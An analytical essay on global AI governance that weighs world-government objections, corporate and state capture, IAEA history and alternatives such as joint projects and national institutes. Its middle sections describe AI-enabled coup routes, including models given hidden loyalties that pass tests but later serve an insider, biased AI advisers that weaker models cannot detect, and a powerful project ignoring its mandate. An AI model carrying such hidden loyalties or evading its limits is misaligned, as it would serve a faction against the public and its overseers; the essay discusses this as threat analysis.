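Supporters reply that a body with one task, no army and members who can leave is not a government. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, notes that global governance can consist of councils and agreements, and could be more democratic than the UN is now. Kant recommended a federation of free states without a state's power over its members. Rawls went further, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and held that international organisations might impose sanctions over grave human rights violations, or even intervene militarily. The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma.

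In his Cato Institute essay, Somin too approves of some international cooperation, including the World Trade Organization and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which curbed chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But he warns that strong global institutions could become a world state without being called one, which would make voters slower to notice the danger.

The supporters' reply works well for the UN's scientific panel and for China's WAICO, which have no announced power to forbid anything. It also works for most inspectorates, although a country that left Belfield's agency would lose its supply of advanced chips. It fails for MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty's coalition would not need its own army because its members could use theirs, including against a country that had left. Its single task would not be narrow either, since it would include tracking researchers.

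MAGIC, the proposed world monopoly, would also have only one task, building advanced AI. But if that AI were as powerful as MAGIC's supporters expect, whoever directed it might be able to raise an army, or might not need one. Members could not safely rely on a right to leave, because they would have given up their own projects while MAGIC's advanced. Kant's worry about losing rivals and Somin's about losing any exit therefore apply almost fully to MAGIC, even though it would levy no taxes and run no police.

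### Capture by companies

A body too weak to tyrannise anyone could still end up serving AI companies. When OpenAI called for international oversight in May 2023, critics with very different politics suspected it of wanting this outcome. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were lobbying for rules that would leave a small number of companies in control of AI.

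The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a favourite of the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance as fast as possible, made a similar charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared the campaign for AI regulation to the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for profit. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

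The AI Now Institute, a New York research group on the left, attacked the industry's power but, unlike Andreessen, wanted much more regulation. Its report *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) warned that relying on audits could strengthen the technology companies and distract from structural remedies. Coeckelbergh, who supports global governance, shares some of this suspicion of the industry. He objects that people like Altman create the problem and then claim to sell the solution, which gives them undemocratic power.

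The critics had their own interests. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. The effects of a rule matter more than the motives behind it, since OpenAI could selfishly propose a good rule or sincerely propose one that protects it from competition.

The fixed costs of regulation would probably favour large firms. If an audit cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but double the cost of a $5 million one. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the overall change had disappeared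 by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. The study is therefore limited evidence about AI, but it suggests that a rule can favour large firms even when they did not ask for it.

Regulators would also depend on the companies for knowledge. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that develop them, and inspectors may hope to work there later. Developers decide what outsiders can see unless the law gives inspectors a right of access. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* expresses the broader fear that heavy regulation lets the best-connected firms concentrate power among themselves.

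Altman answered in India in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked for regulation only of itself and larger companies. Its proposal did exempt projects below a threshold. This exemption protects small developers, but not a challenger about to cross the threshold. It would also protect fewer small developers over time if regulators had to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

OpenAI's later behaviour does not fit the simplest version of the charge, that it wanted licensing to protect it from competitors. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for global regulation. In May 2025 Altman told the US Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, though a company seeking such protection would have had reason to welcome that requirement. The record fits better with a company that supported distant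 rules and resisted nearer ones, which is also a way of influencing regulation.

Amodei's 2026 proposal for a slowdown creates a different risk of capture. Leading companies that agree to limit their progress closely resemble a cartel, and a badly designed limit could preserve their lead. But they would also give up some income from new models, so the proposal is not plainly selfish. The risk would depend largely on whether outsiders could change or end the limit and whether newcomers could catch up while it lasted.

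### Capture by states

Governments have already tried to put a dangerous technology under international control. In March 1946 a group led by the US officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The group doubted that inspection alone would work, because if countries could lawfully run such plants, inspectors would have to prove what each one was for. Under an international monopoly, any such plant run by a country would itself be a violation. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no government could seize them all.

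Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN that June. His main addition was that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it insisted on keeping the veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and a UN majority friendly to Washington could have voted to punish it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one study that concluded Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and another that also blames Cold War tensions, secrecy and domestic politics for the plan's failure. Stalin was already trying to build a bomb, so he might have refused even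 a fairer plan.

Removing the veto would have let the 1946 authority punish a great power, but it also made the authority look like a tool that power's rival could use against it. MAGIC would face the same problem because it closely resembles the 1946 authority. MIRI's draft avoids this problem only because its Council could not act against the United States or China.

The IAEA later received much weaker powers. A board of 35 countries directs it. The outgoing board chooses 13 of the members, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. Its inspectors work under agreements that each state has accepted. If the board finds a serious breach, it can report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions or the use of force.

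In Iraq, the agency first missed a violation and later failed to stop a war. During the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while the government ran a secret enrichment programme, partly in a complex they were inspecting. They learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded two weeks later and found no revived programme.

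In North Korea, inspectors did notice a problem. In 1993 the agency asked to see two sites that might reveal undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions. The government expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced it was withdrawing from the NPT a month later, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. A 2015 deal gave inspectors unusually close access, but the United States left it in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on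 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and accused it of giving the attackers a pretext.

The most obvious fault in the International Atomic Energy Agency's record is weakness. The agency could not see enough of what Iraq was doing, compel North Korea to open its sites or keep the United States in the Iran nuclear deal. Unequal treatment is almost as obvious a fault. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and those countries choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

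There is also some evidence of capture, although powerful states haven't always controlled the agency. A leaked American cable from 2009 described its incoming director, Yukiya Amano, as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision". In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, a separate UN inspectorate in Iraq, to spy on the Iraqi government. But ElBaradei publicly contradicted Washington before the 2003 invasion, and he won a third term in 2005 although the Bush administration tried to prevent it.

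The IAEA's record offers little support for the fear that an inspectorate will become tyrannical. It is much weaker evidence about MAGIC or MIRI's coalition, because governments never gave the IAEA the power to own the technology, punish violators or use force.

An AI inspectorate would also differ from the IAEA in what it had to inspect. Hatz lists common objections to the nuclear comparison, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Stolen knowledge would also be worth more, because an inspector with full access to a frontier model might be able to copy it, whereas measuring a country's uranium doesn't give an inspector any uranium. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company would therefore gain a great deal by placing someone inside the agency. For similar reasons, McBride and Thierer think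 states are very unlikely to grant the access needed to check AI systems.

Inspectors could be limited to counting chips and checking how much computation a data centre used. They would then see fewer secrets they could steal, and governments might be more willing to admit them. But they would learn little about what the models could do, so the agency would have to rely on the developers for that information.

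## Would power be less concentrated without a global body?

Without a global AI body, power over frontier AI would stay for now with a few companies in the United States and China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, while Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The internet-policy researcher Konstantinos Komaitis writes in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) that a few companies control much of the compute, capital and expertise.

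Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, but they carry almost no influence. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders' holding company holds one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. The founders would keep that vote even if they gave away nearly all their other stock. A separate trust limits their control by electing most of the board. But public shareholders choose neither the founders nor the trustees, and Anthropic told them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

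American oversight of the leading AI companies is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each developer should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls and bring in an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its own board would receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the digital-policy writer James Görgen (2026) objects that no public authority would see what the auditors found. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns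 day of accelerating ambition*).

Open-weight models spread some of this power. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. At today's pace of progress, a gap that short makes it hard for one company to exploit its lead for long, but three months would matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also notes in *Extreme power concentration* that companies already use some models they have not released, so the true gap is wider than the public one.

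### How a small group could seize power

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the many people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan or stop working. Large projects have always needed such people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Replacing them with AI systems would remove this check, unless developers had trained the systems to refuse illegal orders.

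*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research non-profit Forethought, describes the main routes to such a coup. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person later. The model might then pass the loyalty on to the successors it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match.

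These routes do not depend on who owns the project. A chief executive could order the hidden loyalty, and a president could demand the obedient army. In an international project, the director might do either, or the country hosting the data centres might place its own engineers on the training team. Votes on a governing board would not help much if its members could not tell what the AI was loyal to.

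In an imaginary scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government merges all American AI development under a nine-seat council, and a company called Apex AI gets three of the seats. Apex never wins a majority, but the council's AI advisers run on Apex's systems and subtly favour the company, and less advanced models cannot find traces of the bias. An international board that bought its AI systems from one member would have the same weakness.

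Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of the strongest capabilities. The audits would need people outside the project with enough skill to find what insiders had hidden. Such people are easier to find when several organisations are building similar systems.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging western developers into one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and no western competitor would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project and the US government would probably become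 so close that neither could easily check the other.

In return, western developers would stop racing one another and might have more time for safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be modest, since regulation could also slow the race and competitors sometimes push each other to be more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this push towards care a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

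The effects on China are harder to predict. Pooling western chips might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal the western model. A single project would probably have better security than several, although thieves would have more to gain from breaking in.

Forethought describes this work as a rough research note and warns that nobody should be confident merging would be good. It worries more about concentrated power partly because it puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. A reader who agrees with MIRI that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has reason to accept much more concentration to end the race. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about a single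 dominant project, acknowledges that coordinating on high safety standards may be harder with many developers.

Competition between states could also produce the concentration of power it is supposed to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing for superintelligence could be overtaken, start a war or lose control of the AI. If one country won a decisive advantage, it could replace today's world of separate powers with a hierarchy. The one hopeful sign they see is that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

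### From first project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which a project builds AGI that reliably follows instructions. The project's governing board decides what rules the AI obeys and can later change them. The AI then speeds up AI research until the project is far ahead of everyone else. With such a lead, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice and could decide for itself whether to give any power back.

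The argument depends on AI progress becoming very fast, lasting a long time and happening mostly inside one project. If competitors caught up within months, or if the project needed outside suppliers at every step, no world government would follow. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but thinks the evidence doesn't rule it out.

A private company is the least likely to reach this position, since its government has far more force and could seize it. No higher authority could seize a national project, though other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chip-making. An international project would face the fewest outside checks, because its members might include every country in the chip supply chain and most of the countries strong enough to resist it.

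Forethought nonetheless prefers an international project in this scenario because the members could check each other. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, whereas nobody in a company has comparable power over its chief executive. This is compatible with the 2024 note, which compared one western project with several. The later note considers who should run the first project if it is going to dominate anyway.

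Only democracies would be members. Forethought thinks a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and that wider membership might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. But people's opinions about their own government are weak evidence of how its diplomats would vote on an international board.

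Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone else adds little more. On that scale, excluding billions of people looks like a small loss. They would have no vote in what might become their government. Forethought would instead offer them a share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

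The coalition's rules would also be temporary, like the first rules of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes and accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. So a dominant country has kept a promise to renegotiate before. Intelsat could not disarm its members, however, and a project with superintelligence might be able to ignore the end of its mandate.

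### What joint development would change

MAGIC, the proposed world monopoly on advanced AI, would do more to end the AI race than a merger of western projects would. China would have no separate project to speed up if it joined, which would remove one of Forethought's main objections to merging western projects. But without China's project as an outside check, anyone who gained control of MAGIC would face no competitor with similar AI.

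Its supporters can reply that rival governments would watch each other inside the organisation more closely than companies watch each other. Some design choices would strengthen their case. MAGIC could spread its data centres across member states, as the 1946 plan would have spread nuclear plants. Forethought suggests that a central project could be limited to training base models and testing their safety, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. But Forethought doubts that any plan so far is robust enough, because such a powerful project might ignore its limits.

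In 2023 Buterin ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by a decade or let one group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. The groups included companies, governments and a multinational body, and most respondents chose delay whichever group he named. His followers are not a representative sample of the public.

A public CERN for AI that did not restrict other developers would give the companies another competitor. It could give universities and smaller countries access to strong models, and it would employ experts who could challenge companies' claims about their own systems. The race would continue, though, and might speed up if the laboratory tried to win it. To limit the companies' power, the laboratory would have to stay near the frontier, which would take enormous and lasting public spending. If it pulled far ahead, it would become the first project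 that Forethought describes.

In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, Yoshua Bengio proposed a middle option, a network of publicly funded laboratories under multilateral governance. They would study how to build safe AI and defend against dangerous systems. He wanted several laboratories so that a failure in one would not bring down the others and no single laboratory could seize power.

The value of having several laboratories depends on whether the others could stop one that went wrong. Suppose each laboratory had a 10% chance of falling under one person's control. With five independent laboratories, there is about a 41% chance that at least one would fall and a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five would. The network is much safer than MAGIC if four laboratories can contain a fifth that has fallen, and more dangerous if one is enough to overpower the world. Common governance and shared code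 would weaken the protection, because one corrupt official or hidden loyalty could affect all five at once.

### Alternatives without a joint developer

The Trump administration's alternative is cooperation among friendly market economies. Pax Silica, its AI supply chain coalition, held a second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. There, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant that countries should contribute to new technology as specialised partners rather than try to build every layer themselves. His colleague Christopher Landau credited American companies with building frontier AI and dismissed global AI governance at the UN and WAICO as a myth.

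This approach keeps several companies in competition and gives no international official power over them. But partners that specialise will depend on American firms for frontier models and on the US government for permission to buy them. A partner that makes essential chips or equipment would have some leverage because it could withhold them, though most countries have nothing comparable.

The threat of sabotage could also keep power divided. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expect it to work without a world authority, because each great power already has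 a reason to stop the others.

Such deterrence requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, and that fear of falling behind can make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government could therefore bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Only states capable of sabotage would have this veto, and it would protect other countries only when their interests matched those of the states that had it. It would not necessarily stop a president from using AI against his own citizens if foreign rivals did not feel threatened.

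Buterin's defensive technology programme, d/acc, would make attacks less useful whoever carried them out. He wants to speed up work on cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics, software that developers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what is true without a central censor, among other things. This could make ordinary people safer without the surveillance that Bostrom considered. Better defences would also give a weaker country or company more time to resist a stronger one.

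The programme has no central office for anyone to capture, but it also has no way to stop a developer that pulls far ahead. The companies with the best AI may also build the best defences, leaving customers dependent on them for protection. Some of the tools could also help attackers, who can use flaw-finding software to break into systems. Buterin's fallback, the hardware pause, would need the international bodies that defensive technology is partly meant to avoid.

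Komaitis would build up public expertise in many countries and connect it. His example is the internet, where separate organisations develop technical standards, coordinate addresses and manage names, and none of them runs the whole network. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, teams for responding to attacks multiplied in different countries and industries, and a forum founded in 1990 let them share what they learned. Komaitis wants national AI institutes to work similarly, testing models and investigating incidents with methods that others can reproduce. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with local languages that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

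He acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. The institutes would still need companies to let them examine the models, and they could not block a release unless a government gave them that power. The best-funded institutes might also write the common standards and decide which others qualified for access. Even the internet was partly under one government's control, as the US held a contract overseeing its central naming functions until 2016. Still, an institute under one government's influence could not silence the rest, and countries too small to match American or Chinese AI could pool their expertise. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues for cooperation among such countries.

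### Who could abuse power, and who could stop them

Several of these arrangements could operate together. For example, national institutes could test models from both a public laboratory and private companies. Forethought also suggests that separate developers might all need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. A global inspectorate would therefore not require a global monopoly on AI development.

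| Arrangement | Who could abuse power | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Today's companies | Founders, chief executives, or the government that regulates them | Courts, legislators, competitors and, for a few months' lag, users of open-weight models |
| One national project | The head of state or the project's leaders | Other branches of government; foreign states with nuclear weapons or control of chip supplies |
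| MAGIC | Its director, its host state or a bloc of members | Other members, if they can inspect the AI and still control some of the hardware |
| CERN for AI | Its management or largest funders | Funders, companies and national projects, unless it gets far ahead |
| Bengio's network | The leaders of one laboratory, or whoever controls the common governance | The other laboratories, if their AI is about as capable |
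| US-led coalition | Washington and the leading American companies | American voters and courts; partners that make essential equipment |
| Mutual sabotage | Any great power that attacks on a false alarm or a pretext | Rival great powers, by threatening to retaliate |
| Defensive technology | A developer that gets ahead of everyone's defences | Users and weaker states, for as long as the defences hold |
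| National institutes | Companies that withhold access, or the governments behind the largest institutes | Other institutes can expose abuse; only governments can punish it |
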